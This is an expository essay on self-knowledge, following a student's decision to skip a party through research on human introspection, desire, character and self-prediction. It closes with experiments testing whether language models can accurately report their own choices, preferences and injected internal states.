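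Morris, Perlmutter and colleagues (2025) studied less obvious influences in *Are people aware of biases in their judgment and decision-making?* They gave 727 people tasks that induce 11 well-known biases, such as the halo effect, in which liking a person improves one's opinion of their other qualities. Participants then said whether and how each bias had affected them. Their reports correlated with the actual effects at between 0.3 and 0.45. Many individuals were almost perfectly accurate, but reports with a correlation of 0.45 account for only about a fifth of the variation in how strongly people were influenced.

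The newest results extend this to perception. In their May 2026 talk *Introspecting visual biases*, Perlmutter, Firestone and Phillips reported that people can introspect three classic visual biases, which researchers had widely assumed to be inaccessible to introspection.

Together, the later studies count against the claim that people never have better access to their reasons than an observer. They do not show how far the student should trust her own explanation. Morris and colleagues could check their participants' reports because each participant made 100 similar choices. The student made only one, and many different weights for the exam, the party and her tiredness would have led her to decline.

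### How much access people think they have

People might allow for these errors if they expected them. In a series of surveys, Kozuch and Nichols (2011, *Awareness of Unawareness*) found that people do not think they have complete access to their own minds. On a scale from 1 to 7, students gave an average of 5.34 when asked whether someone paying close attention to his thoughts could still fail to know *why* he was deciding, thinking or feeling something. They were less sure that he could fail to know *that* he was doing so, with an average of 4.09.

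Students expected more access to decisions than to other things. They tended to agree that they could usually see what led them to make a decision (5.47), and agreed less that they could see what led to an urge (4.69).

Kozuch and Nichols then described two older experiments to the students and asked whether the people in them would have known what had influenced them. One was the experiment with "ocean", "moon" and Tide. In the other, researchers gave people a dummy pill before a series of electric shocks and told some of them that it would cause palpitations and butterflies in the stomach. Those people accepted four times as much current as the others, apparently because they blamed the pill for the effects of the shocks. The students mostly expected people not to notice the effect of the word pair (3.19), but to be aware of blaming the pill (5.23). In the original experiment, only 3 of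 12 people said they had blamed the pill.

A further survey suggested that this is because people expect to be aware of an influence if it looks like a reason. Respondents thought that players in a money game would be more likely to know it if a webcam had made them generous than if a drawing of an eye had. Unlike the drawing, a webcam means that someone may be watching, which is a sensible reason to behave well.

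Decision scientists seem to make the opposite mistake. Morris and colleagues described their study of homes to 147 of them and asked how accurately people would report their weights. On average they predicted a correlation of 0.44, and only three predicted a correlation as high as 0.80. So depending on the kind of choice, ordinary people can overestimate introspection and experts can underestimate it.

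The students' answers also bear on the idea that people think their choices are undetermined because they assume they would notice anything that determined them. Kozuch and Nichols suggest something similar, and their finding that people expect more access to decisions than to urges fits this idea. But people only expect that they will usually see what leads to a decision, and the pill experiment suggests that they may see it less often than they expect.

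### What would have changed the choice

If the student is wrong about why she declined, she can also be wrong about what she would have done otherwise. She says that she stayed in because of the chapters, and adds, "If I'd already read them, I would have gone." If tiredness kept her in, this is false, because she would still have been tired after reading them and would have found another reason to stay at home.

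The woman who chose Home A can make this mistake even if she identifies every influence and only gets the weights wrong. She gave size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen 0.20. Suppose she believes the weights were 0.60 and 0.40. These weights fit her choice, since they give Home A 0.56 and Home B 0.54. She will think the choice was close and that she would have taken Home B if its kitchen had been perfect, because raising its kitchen score from 0.9 to 1 adds 0.04 to its total. With her real weights it adds only 0.02, which is too little to close the 0.235 gap between the homes.

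The student can still be right that she would have got to the party if she had chosen to go. She may be wrong, though, about what would have led her to *choose* to go, and both Mill and many compatibilists rely on claims about that. Those claims may be true of her, but her own account of her reasons is only one piece of evidence for them. Watching what she does when the reasons change would be better evidence.

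She may reply that she is sure it was the chapters. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people feel sure when they see few possible causes, when those causes are noticeable and plausible, and when similar causes have gone with similar results before. Two unread chapters on the night before an exam meet all these conditions whether or not they influenced her choice. In the photograph experiment, people were as confident about choices they had not made as about those they had. *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024) found that people rejected even the outcome they had wanted, with very high confidence, if they had reached it by a wrong movement. Morris and colleagues found that people who described themselves as insightful were no more accurate about their choices than anyone else.

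Confidence would be useful if it were *calibrated*, meaning that people were right about nine in ten of the explanations they are 90 per cent sure of, six in ten of those they are 60 per cent sure of, and so on. Researchers could test this by asking people how sure they are of each weight they report, then checking the reported weights against weights estimated from their choices. If the test showed that the student was calibrated about decisions like this one, her confidence about the chapters would be a good reason to believe her. Without such a test, neither she nor her flatmate can tell from her confidence whether she is remembering her reason or supplying a plausible one.

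## What a person can know about their own desires and character

When the student says she would have gone if she had wanted to, she implies that on balance she did not want to. She may also mean that she *might well* have wanted to, because she is the sort of person who sometimes puts her friends before her work. She needs to know her desires to be sure of the first claim and her character to be sure of the second. If she never risks a bad mark, there was little chance of her wanting to go, even though the bus would have got her there.

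Her flatmate will have opinions about both. Whether she knows something he doesn't depends partly on how people find out what they want. Philosophers and psychologists have given three main accounts of this.

### Noticing a desire

On the simplest account, the student is aware of wanting to go much as she is aware of an itch. In 1968 the philosopher David Armstrong described introspection as a "self-scanning process in the brain", separate from the states it scans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more detailed version that Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich proposed in 2003. They think a monitoring mechanism in the mind copies the content of a desire, puts "I desire that" in front of it, and stores the result as a belief. When the phone rang, the student had a desire with the content "I go to the party", and the mechanism gave her the belief that she desired to go. Her flatmate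 has no such mechanism connected to the student's desires.

Alvin Goldman objected that the mechanism Nichols and Stich propose would have to recognise that it was copying a desire rather than, say, a fear. According to Nichols and Stich, a state is a desire because of what typically causes it and what it typically causes. A simple scanner could not detect these causes and effects, just as nobody can tell by glancing at a key which doors it opens. Nichols and Stich might reply that the mind has a separate mechanism for each kind of state.

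Goldman also asked how the mechanism could register how strong a desire is. This matters more to the student, because she wanted both to go to the party and to pass the exam. She can know that she had both desires without knowing which was stronger. If she infers from having stayed in that her desire to pass was stronger, she is relying on evidence that her flatmate has too.

### Interpreting oneself

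The psychologist Daryl Bem argued in 1972 that people often learn their own attitudes by watching what they do. A woman might realise that she likes Thai food when she notices that she keeps driving across town to get it. Bem cited a 1959 experiment in which Leon Festinger and Merrill Carlsmith paid students either one dollar or twenty to tell someone that a dull task had been enjoyable. The students who received one dollar later rated the task as more enjoyable. On Bem's *self-perception theory*, they noticed that they had praised the task for almost nothing and concluded, as an onlooker would, that they must have liked it.

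Festinger thought instead that they felt uncomfortable about having lied for so little, and changed their opinion to relieve the discomfort. In 1974 Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper found that people who had argued against their own views did not move towards the position they had argued for if they could blame their tension on a pill. That suggests the discomfort matters, and Bem's theory leaves it out.

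The theory also does not easily explain the student's first impulse, which she felt before she had done anything. Bem said that people depend on their behaviour only "to the extent that internal cues are weak, ambiguous, or uninterpretable". His theory is therefore more plausible for mild preferences than for strong temptations.

The philosopher Peter Carruthers allows for more kinds of evidence. He argues that people use a single faculty to attribute attitudes to themselves and to others, a theory that Rimkevičius (2019) defends in *The Opacity of Mind and Experiments on Intuition, Meditation, and Free Will*. On this theory, the faculty evolved for understanding other people and works only from what a person senses, including inner speech, mental images and bodily feelings. The student pictured the party, heard herself think "that would be fun", and felt her mood lift. Her mind interpreted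 these as signs that she wanted to go. She had more evidence than her flatmate, but she used it in the same way he would have. Carruthers also expects people to misread themselves when the sensory evidence misleads them, which would help account for people's false explanations of their choices.

The best objection is that people sometimes seem to know what they are thinking without any such evidence. One participant carrying Russell Hurlburt's beeper reported that when it sounded, she was wondering whether a friend would pick her up in his car or his truck, with no words or pictures in mind. If she was right, she knew what she was wondering without anything sensory to interpret. Carruthers can reply that she quickly worked it out from her circumstances, since she was expecting a lift. But someone expecting a lift could be wondering about many things, so he needs to explain why she settled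 on this one.

Nichols and Stich also point to autistic people who do badly on tests of what others believe but describe their own mental states in autobiographies. If they are right, knowing one's own mind does not depend on the faculty for understanding others. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because people writing autobiographies have plenty of time to interpret themselves.

### Asking what is worth wanting

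If someone asks you whether you believe it will rain tomorrow, you will probably think about the clouds and the forecast, not about yourself. Richard Moran, in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), and Alex Byrne, in *Transparency and Self-Knowledge* (2018), think that something similar often happens with desires. When the student asks herself if she wants to go, she thinks about who will be there and how tired she will be in the morning. If going seems worthwhile, she answers that she wants to.

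Byrne treats this as an inference from "going would be desirable" to "I want to go", which is usually correct because people mostly want what seems desirable to them. It also gives her an advantage over her flatmate without any inner scanner, because the fact that the party seems desirable to *her* is a much better guide to her own desires than to his. Moran puts more weight on her role in forming the desire. In his view, when she answers the question by considering reasons, she is making up her mind.

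The main difficulty is that people can want what they consider worthless and fail to want what they consider good. A woman who has given up smoking may think that a cigarette has nothing to recommend it and still crave one. Another time she may lie on the sofa, convinced that a swim would be pleasant and good for her, and have no wish to get up. If she tried to work out what she wants by considering what is worth wanting, she would be wrong both times. Byrne could say that the cigarette still strikes her as attractive in some way, and that this is enough for his inference. But then she has to notice how strongly it attracts her, which looks a lot like being directly aware of a desire. Moran can accept that people simply discover their cravings, since his account mainly concerns desires that depend on a person's reasons.

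### Finding out and making up one's mind

A waiter asks a man whether he wants soup or salad. The man has no preference. He thinks for a moment and says "Soup". He has made a choice and told the waiter what to bring, rather than discovered a desire for soup that he already had when he sat down.

His answer is an *avowal*, a statement that expresses a state of mind instead of reporting evidence about it. The student may have been doing the same when she told her friend, "I want to stay in tonight." If so, her words settled the matter with an authority that nobody else's could have. Her flatmate would have been guessing if he had said, "She wants to stay in." A judge has a similar authority when he says, "The court is adjourned," because he adjourns the court by saying so and is not reporting something he has observed.

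An example from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) helps to show the difference between an observation and a decision. A man goes round a shop with a shopping list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the detective writes "butter" when the man has bought margarine, the detective's list is wrong. If the man's own list says "butter" and he buys margarine, the mistake is in what he bought, not in his list. An observation is like the detective's list, and a decision is like the shopper's. If the student had decided at seven to stay in and then left for the party at nine, she would have failed to do what she had decided, but she would not have misperceived anything at seven.

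A choice may feel open beforehand partly because a person who hasn't made up her mind has no decision to find. But the past may still have determined what she will decide, and she can't tell from the act of deciding whether it has.

Her authority also has limits. The next morning she can decide what to do that day, but she can't decide what she wanted the night before, or what she would have wanted if she had slept that afternoon. She needs evidence to know those things. Even a sincere decision about the future may not hold. Moran discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a gambler who has resolved never to play again, and finds the next day, as he nears the table, that yesterday's resolution does nothing to stop him unless he makes it again. He can decide not to play, but if he has broken the same promise five times, he should take that record into account when predicting what he will do,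 just as anyone else should.

### Schopenhauer and Mill on character

Philosophers today generally doubt that people can directly introspect their own character, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Schopenhauer went further in his prize essay, holding that each person's character is inborn and never changes, and that people learn their own character only from experience, as they learn other people's. On this view, a man who thinks he is brave finds out whether he is when he first faces real danger. Before a hard choice, he knows no more about what he will decide than about what a stranger in his place would.

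Schopenhauer distinguished being able to do what one wills from being able to will otherwise. His view of character adds that people don't know in advance what they are going to will. Janaway explains that for Schopenhauer an action "merely reveals the character" it came from. Janaway's article opens with the writer Richard Holloway's remark that what we discover in life is "the person we have been revealed to be".

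A single action reveals less than this suggests. A soldier who runs away in his first battle may be a coward, or he may not have slept for three days. The claim that character never changes is also doubtful. In 2000 Brent Roberts and Wendy DelVecchio combined many studies that had measured people's traits twice, on average almost seven years apart. The correlation between the two measurements was about 0.54 for people of college age and 0.74 for people over fifty. Students who are more outgoing than their friends will therefore often still be more outgoing years later, but many will not. Schopenhauer could say that only these students' conduct has changed, because they have learned better ways to get what they always wanted. But if he can say that about any change in conduct, it is hard to see what could show that he was wrong.

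Mill took a different view in *A System of Logic* (1843). He agreed that people's circumstances form their characters, but he counted a person's own desire to change as one of those circumstances, and an influential one. He thought people can't change their characters just by willing it and have to will the means instead. The student could not become more diligent just by deciding to be, but she could start working in the library, where her phone gets no signal, and after a year she might find it easy to turn down invitations.

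Mill imagined a follower of Robert Owen, the social reformer who taught that a person's circumstances make his character for him, replying that a person can change only if he wishes to and does not choose whether to have that wish. Mill answered "Most true." He thought the wish usually comes from suffering the consequences of one's own character or from admiring someone else's. But he thought having no power to change was very different from having a power that one will use only if one wants to.

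Mill says the feeling that we could change our character if we wished is itself "the feeling of moral freedom which we are conscious of." On his account, a person who has this feeling knows, even while giving in to a temptation, that he could resist it. This is hard to reconcile with Mill's later argument that nobody is conscious of an ability. By that argument, the person can only have inferred that he could resist. Mill comes close to admitting this when he adds that someone who has tried to change and failed is, to that extent, not free. A gambler may feel sure that he could stop, but Mill would judge his freedom by what happened when he tried.

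Like Schopenhauer, Mill makes past conduct the main evidence of character, but he thinks conduct can also change character. Each evening in the library may show the student how diligent she is and also make her more diligent. Her record is therefore a less reliable guide to what she could become for Mill than for Schopenhauer.

### Predicting one's own good deeds

Mill thought that anyone who thoroughly knew a person's character and motives could predict what that person would do, and that people do not feel less free when their friends can foresee their choices. Psychologists have since compared people's predictions about themselves with their predictions about others.

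Epley and Dunning (2000), in *Feeling "holier than thou"*, investigated why people expect to behave more generously than their peers, whether because they think too well of themselves or too badly of everyone else. In one study, students said whether they and their peers would buy a daffodil in an upcoming charity sale for the American Cancer Society. After the sale, the researchers checked who had bought one. Dunning (2013), in *The paradox of knowing*, gives the results alongside those of two other studies, one on voting in a US presidential election and one using a *prisoner's dilemma*. In this game, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray.

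| | Predicted for themselves | Predicted for others | Actually did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a daffodil | 83% | 56% | 43% |
| Voting | 90% | 67% | 61% |
| Cooperating in the game | 84% | 64% | 61% |

In each case people were much too optimistic about themselves, and also too optimistic about others, but by much less. Even if everyone who bought a daffodil had said they would, only 43 of every 83 people who said they would buy one did, or about 52 per cent.

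Some of these students may have been expressing an intention rather than predicting what they would do. If a student says "Of course I'll buy one" and then walks past the stall, one could say that her mistake was in what she did rather than in what she said. But the students knew that people forget, run out of cash or change their minds. They allowed for this when they predicted what others would do, but not enough in their own case.

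Dunning reports that people were not noticeably better than others at predicting which of them would vote. They could have been better even if they overestimated how often they would vote, because a consistent overestimate can still separate likely voters from unlikely ones. In one of the voting studies, people's predictions about themselves correlated with what they did at 0.51, while predictions by strangers who had only five pieces of information about a person's view of the election reached 0.48. In the study in the table, the information others received included how interested the person was and how pleased they would be if their candidate won, feelings that only the person could report at first hand. People had better access to their own interest in the election, but they were hardly any better at working out from it whether they would vote.

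People also underestimate how much a situation will affect them. Emily Balcetis and David Dunning showed students a scene in which a research assistant spills a box of jigsaw pieces, and asked whether they would help pick them up. The students put their own chance of helping at about 90 per cent, whether they were alone or in a group of three. They predicted that the rate for other people would fall from 72 per cent alone to 50 per cent in a group. When the researchers staged the accident, the actual rate fell from 50 to 23 per cent. The students were too optimistic about everybody, but they were nearly right about how much difference the group would make to other people.

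People sometimes expect themselves to behave worse than they would. Urban (2024), in *Published in JESP*, describes two experiments by Simen Bø and Hallgeir Sjåstad with more than 3,000 people in total in Canada and the United States. They repeated a study in which some people had a chance to cheat on a maths task, while others imagined the task and predicted what they would do. As in the original study, people cheated much less than the others predicted they themselves would. The difference was about 0.7 standard deviations both times, but it did not appear with another test of honesty, so it may depend on the task. People also expected others to cheat much more than they would themselves, so on the maths task their predictions about others were even less accurate. Predicting one's own behaviour from beliefs about people in general is therefore not always more accurate than predicting it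 from beliefs about oneself.

### Conduct under pressure

People's predictions of their own behaviour can be much worse when they have to predict how they would act under pressure from someone in authority. Researchers in Amsterdam told 149 students about a planned experiment on sensory deprivation, and said that people in an earlier version had panicked and hallucinated. A stern experimenter then asked each student to write an enthusiastic message persuading friends to take part, without mentioning the harm. The students could report him anonymously to a research committee. Seventy-seven per cent wrote the message and did not report him. Another 138 students only read a description of the situation, and 4 per cent of them thought they would have complied. If the two groups were alike, at least seven in ten of the second group were wrong about what they would have done.

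They were also wrong about other people, though less so: they expected 19 per cent of typical students to comply. Knowing their own personalities better might not have helped. The researchers measured six broad traits, including honesty and agreeableness, and found no significant differences in them between those who complied, those who refused and those who reported the experimenter. But only 35 students refused or reported him, so the study could have missed small differences.

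Learning how others behaved does not seem to correct the error. In Stanley Milgram's experiments in the 1960s, 65 per cent of people followed orders to give a man what they believed were dangerous electric shocks. Other researchers asked participants what they would have done, and telling half of them this figure first made no significant difference to their answers.

This kind of case fits Schopenhauer's view best. A student reading a description at her desk can imagine the request, but she can't easily imagine how awkward it would be to refuse a man who is standing there waiting, so she has to be in the room to find out.

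### Traits that friends judge better

Knowing one's character takes more than predicting one action, because character shows over many actions. Vazire (2010), in *Who Knows What About a Person*, compared how well people judge their own traits with how well others judge them. She expected people to be better judges of their own traits when those traits are hard to see from outside, such as anxiety. For very desirable or undesirable traits, such as intelligence, she expected others to judge better, because people have too much at stake to judge themselves fairly.

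The 165 participants rated themselves, and four friends and up to four strangers rated them too. Simine Vazire also tested the participants to get a measure that did not depend on anyone's ratings. According to Washington University in St. Louis's *Others may know us better than we know ourselves, study finds* (2010), they took an IQ test and joined a group discussion with no appointed leader, to show who took charge. They also gave a two-minute speech to a stern experimenter on what they liked and disliked about their bodies. Observers watched the recordings for nervous movements of the hands and mouth.

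In *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (2010), an essay for the National Humanities Center, Vazire reports that people judged their own anxiety and self-esteem more accurately than their friends did. Friends were more accurate about intelligence and creativity, and neither was more accurate about talkativeness and assertiveness. The anxiety test did not favour the participants, because observers measured anxiety by outward signs that friends could also have seen on other occasions.

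Vazire found that friends and relatives gave more flattering ratings than people gave themselves, so lower bias does not explain why friends judged better. But the people whose friends rated their intelligence highest did tend to score highest, whereas the people who rated themselves highest did not. The friends' ranking would be more useful for a question like "Am I cleverer than most of my friends?"

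In an earlier study, Vazire and Matthias Mehl had participants spend four days wearing a recorder that switched on at intervals. Overall, participants described their own behavior about as accurately as people close to them did. Those close to them knew better how often the participants went to class, but less well how much they argued. The student might bear this in mind when she describes herself as hard-working.

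Later tests give the model only partial support. In a project report on the site Grantome, Vazire called her 2010 evidence about desirable and undesirable traits preliminary. Beer and Vazire (2017), in *Evaluating the predictive validity of personality trait judgments*, recorded 87 people over two days and found modest effects. Neubauer, Pribil and colleagues (2018), in *The self–other knowledge asymmetry in cognitive intelligence, emotional intelligence, and creativity*, tested 448 Austrian pupils on six abilities and had two classmates rate each pupil. Both the pupils and their classmates judged creativity with some accuracy, whereas Vazire had found it to be a blind spot. Among the 14-year-olds, only classmates could judge a pupil's verbal intelligence, and only the pupils themselves could judge how well they managed their emotions.

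Moral traits may be especially hard to judge in oneself. *The Illusion of Moral Superiority* reviews evidence that people overrate themselves more on traits like honesty than on other good qualities, such as competence. *Being good to look good* cites an analysis of 111 studies in which the importance people said they placed on morality was only weakly related to how morally they behaved.

### What the student knows better than her flatmate

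The student knows better than her flatmate that she felt tempted when the phone rang, that she pictured the party, and that the thought of the exam made her uneasy. He can learn about these thoughts and feelings only from what she says or shows. Her advantage does not depend on which account of desire is right, since even Carruthers accepts that she has access to inner speech and images that her flatmate cannot observe. Her advantage is greatest at the time, and by the next morning she is relying on memory.

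A person may also know some of her lasting traits better than an observer does, if those traits mostly concern how she feels. She has been present for all her anxious evenings, including those when she seemed calm, so she can probably say better than he can whether she is an anxious person. Whether she is diligent, generous or easily led depends on what she does, and he may have seen enough of that to judge as well as she can. Neither has much evidence about how she would act under pressures she has never faced.

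This makes "I might well have wanted to go" one of her less certain claims. That claim is about how easily her preference could have changed, and her temptation at seven o'clock is only part of the evidence. Her flatmate has watched her get ready for exams for two years, so if she wants a good estimate of how close she came to going, she could tell him how tempted she felt and ask what he thinks.

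## Reports by language models about their own decisions

The flatmate can help the student estimate how close she came to going, but neither of them can take her back to seven o'clock and let her answer again. Researchers can return a language model, a program that answers questions by continuing a text one word at a time, to the same point in a text and let it answer again. They can also change what goes on inside the model and see whether its reports about itself change. These experiments neither assume that a model is conscious nor test whether it is.

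### Rerunning a choice

A language model takes the text so far and calculates a probability for every *token* (a word or part of a word) that might come next. A separate step draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) calls this a stochastic policy, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next step in a given situation.

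Suppose a researcher describes the student's evening to a model and asks for a one-word answer, "stay" or "go". The model gives "stay" a probability of 0.7 and "go" 0.3, and a random draw produces "stay". The researcher then draws 100 more answers from exactly the same text and gets "stay" about 70 times and "go" about 30 times. So the model could have answered "go" the first time, in the sense that the same model sometimes answers "go" to the same text.

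The researcher learned this from the reruns, not by asking the model. If she had asked, the model might have said correctly that it could have answered "go", or incorrectly that "stay" was the only answer it could have given, but neither reply would have changed the count.

The answers vary because the program draws a new random number each time. Apart from small rounding differences, the network always calculates the same probabilities, 0.7 for "stay" and 0.3 for "go". The program then draws a number between 0 and 1 and picks "stay" if it is below 0.7. If the first number was 0.41 and the researcher restores it along with the text, she will get "stay" 100 times out of 100. Computers usually calculate such numbers from a starting value by a fixed rule, so the 30 "go" answers are no evidence against determinism. They show that something other than the text and the network settled the answer.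 A libertarian would not call the choice free, since the number that decided it came from outside the network and had nothing to do with the exam or the party.

The draw also depends on a setting called *temperature*. At temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, the probability of "stay" becomes 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.84. At 0, the program always takes the most likely word, so all 100 reruns would give "stay".

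The network does the same calculation at every temperature. If the researcher asks, "Could you have said 'go'?", the network receives the word "stay" as part of the text, but not the random number or the temperature. The probabilities it gives to "yes" and "no" will therefore be the same whether or not "go" was possible, so its answer cannot show that "go" was possible.

A model might be able to infer its temperature from a longer answer, because a high setting produces odder writing. In 2025 Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan reported that a model could correctly identify its own temperature after writing a sentence. But *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a later study in which such reports followed the style of the text rather than the actual setting. Another model that saw the same text could infer the temperature just as accurately. The first model was judging itself by its own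 output, as Bem thought people often do.

### Predicting their own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model has information about itself that another model lacks. They *fine-tuned* Llama 70B (trained it further) to answer questions about its own behaviour. A typical question gave a prompt and asked what the second letter of the model's answer would be. They found the correct letter by running the prompt separately. They also trained GPT-4o, a more capable model, on the same facts about Llama.

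On kinds of prompt that neither model had seen in training, Llama and GPT-4o each predicted their own behaviour better than the other model did. Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, compared with 31.8 per cent for GPT-4o's predictions of Llama. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4 per cent of the time, compared with 36.6 per cent for Llama's predictions of GPT-4o. Giving GPT-4o more examples of Llama's behaviour did not close the gap in predicting Llama.

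Memorised facts do not easily explain this. In a further experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on another model's answers, without asking it anything about itself. Its predictions about itself then matched its new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 per cent of the time.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models use *self-simulation*. A model works out internally what it would answer and then picks out the second letter, without writing the answer down. That would explain why the models failed on questions about long answers, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. Llama also had no advantage in predicting whether it would change its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" It was right 74.5 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 76.5 per cent. If self-simulation is the mechanism, the model goes part of the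 way through making the choice and uses the result, rather than observing a disposition it already has. The student could similarly find out how she would answer an invitation by imagining the call.

One of their tests measured whether a model could predict how often its answers would have a given property, such as a particular second letter. A model asked to name an animal might say "cat" in 60 per cent of draws, "bear" in 30 and "bat" in 10, so the second letter would be "a" in 70 per cent and "e" in 30. The researchers drew 20 answers to each prompt and compared the actual proportions with the model's predictions. After Llama was trained on its own behaviour, its average error fell from 23.0 to 8.7, even though the training had shown it only its most likely answers. Another model trained on Llama's behaviour predicted Llama's proportions with an average error of 21.3. So Llama's predictions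 carried some information about other answers it could have given, as well as its most likely one.

Still, a model may predict itself best simply because nothing else is as similar to it. Suppose a pocket calculator has a fault that makes it treat every 7 as a 1. It will predict its own mistakes better than a working calculator will, but any other calculator with the same fault will also predict them better, and neither uses introspection to do so.

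Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested whether models have privileged access to their own probabilities. They took pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and measured the probability that each of 21 models assigned to each sentence. They also asked each model questions such as which sentence was better English. If a model had privileged access, its answers should have followed its own probabilities more closely than those of a nearly identical model, such as a copy trained from a different random starting point, but they did not. A second experiment, on choosing the better next word, gave the same result. Even within a single model, the correlation between answers and probabilities in the grammar test never exceeded 0.25.

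The studies differ in several ways that could account for the conflict. Binder's team trained their models to predict themselves, and Song and colleagues did not. Binder's team also had no nearly identical models for comparison. Finally, Binder's team asked models about themselves, whereas Song and colleagues asked about English, and a model can answer a question about English from what it has learned about grammar without drawing on its own probabilities. Song's result is good evidence that a model's opinions about grammar are not reports of its own tendencies, but weaker evidence that the model could not report those tendencies if asked.

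Naphade and colleagues found that models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them, even without special training. They did not use near twins either, so similarity could explain this too. In their most interesting test, they had a model reason through each ethical dilemma in writing ten times and recorded its decisions. They then asked it to predict its decision without written reasoning. GPT-5.2's predictions were closer to its reasoned decisions than its immediate answers were, which may mean that it had access to where its deliberation would lead. But in another model, Qwen3-32B, the researchers found that asking for a prediction spread the model's attention more widely over the text, and they suggest that this produced a more careful analysis of the dilemma. If so, the better predictions came from considering the dilemma more fully, not from inspecting anything about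 the model.

### Reporting learned preferences

A model that can predict what it will choose may still be unable to report why. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) studied this by giving models preferences that nobody could guess. They invented 100 characters, including a Macbeth who is buying a flat, and assigned each one random weights between −100 and 100 for five features, such as ceiling height. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without including the weights in the training data.

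GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini both learned to choose roughly as the characters would. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily each feature counted in their choices. The reported weights correlated with the weights that actually drove those choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini.

General knowledge of what buyers like cannot explain this, because Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. Before the models learned the characters' choices, their reports correlated with these weights at only 0.10 and −0.01. The models also could not have inferred the weights by rereading their choices, since none appeared in the conversation. When the researchers trained the models on correct reports for half the characters, the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75, close to the 0.80 that people reached when choosing homes. The training also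 improved the models' reports about preferences that the researchers had not given them.

Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models introspected. Learning to choose like Macbeth may by itself have made the models likely to describe his tastes correctly, without introspection.

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained models whose internal workings they could examine. Early in training, their main model chose well, with a correlation of 0.82 between the weights it was meant to use in choosing and those it actually used, but its reports correlated with its actual weights at only about 0.25. Later in training, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, though nobody had trained the model to report anything. Some smaller models learned to choose well but gave reports that tended to be the opposite of their real preferences. A model can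 therefore choose according to a preference without reporting it accurately.

The team then built 32 pairs of models in which both models chose well but only one reported accurately. For each model, they measured which of its newly trained parts mattered for choosing and which for reporting. The similarity between the two patterns was 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the others, where 1 means identical. This suggests that the accurate reports and the choices came partly from the same source inside the model.

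That answers some of the doubt about the original study, but a report can share a source with a decision without being an observation of it. When the model reports Macbeth's weights, it is describing a standing preference, as the student does when she says she usually puts work first. It is not choosing a flat at the time, so it has no decision to observe.

### Planting a concept

Researchers can test whether a report depends on an internal state by changing the state and leaving the text alone, as Lindsey does. He adds a fourth requirement, *metacognitive representation*, to the three described earlier (that a report be accurate, grounded in the state it describes and not based on the model's own output). The model must register that it is in the state before or while reporting it, and not merely turn the state into words.

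He adds the last condition to exclude reports that are true and depend on the state they describe, but that the model could have produced even if nothing in it had registered that state beforehand. Suppose researchers stimulate a model so that the word "love" becomes very likely, and then ask what it is thinking about. It may begin "I am thinking about", as almost any answer would, and then add "love" only because that word is the likeliest.

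His main experiment works as follows:

1. Ask the model to talk about a word, such as "bread", and record its *activations*, the numbers that the network calculates as it processes the text.
2. Subtract the average activations for many other words. The remaining pattern represents bread.
3. In a new conversation, explain that researchers can inject "thoughts" into the model.
4. Add the bread pattern to the activations at one layer of the network, and ask whether the model detects an injected thought and what it is about.
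5. Count a success only if the model coherently says yes, and does so before naming the right concept.
6. Repeat without the injection to see how often the model says yes anyway.

At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials. Anthropic's publicly released models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. The true false-alarm rate is therefore probably below about 3 per cent, so a "yes" is at least six or seven times as likely with an injection as without one. A "no" is much less informative, because the model usually fails to report an injection when there is one.

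The question in step 4 helps with the last condition, because an urge to say "bread" does not by itself produce a "yes". Lindsey also found that injections did not make the model say yes to unrelated questions whose answer was no. But he accepts that his evidence of a metacognitive representation is only indirect, and warns that the model may have made up everything beyond the detection and the name of the concept, such as a claim that the thought felt intense.

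Another of his experiments is closer to the student's case because it concerns what a model meant to do. The researchers showed a model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and then wrote an unrelated answer, such as "bread", in the model's place. When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually replied, correctly, that the word was an accident. The researchers repeated the test but injected the pattern for "bread" while the model was processing the sentence, before the answer appeared. The model now said more often that it had meant to say "bread", and invented a reason why the word had come to mind. Injecting an unrelated concept had less effect, and injecting the pattern for "bread" only after the answer did not produce this change.

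So the model's reports about its intentions depend partly on its earlier internal state, not only on rereading the text. But the researchers had chosen the word, so the new report was false. Wegner and Wheatley's students made a similar mistake when they heard "swan" just before the cursor stopped on one. In both cases, a suitable thought came shortly before the event, and the model and the students reported that they had intended it.

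### Noticing a change without knowing what it is

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. Both models detected many injections but usually could not name the injected concept. When one of them, Qwen, named the wrong concept, its guess was "apple" 74.8 per cent of the time. If Qwen could partly identify the concept, its wrong guesses should have been related to it, such as "water" or "ship" for "ocean". Its repeated guess of the same common noun suggests that it detected only that something was unusual and guessed the rest.

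They then wrote the injected word into the conversation in advance, as though the model had said it unprompted. This helped the models name the concept more than it helped them detect the injection, so the two abilities probably rely on different processes. Lederman and Mahowald compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, because the model detects something and then makes up what it was.

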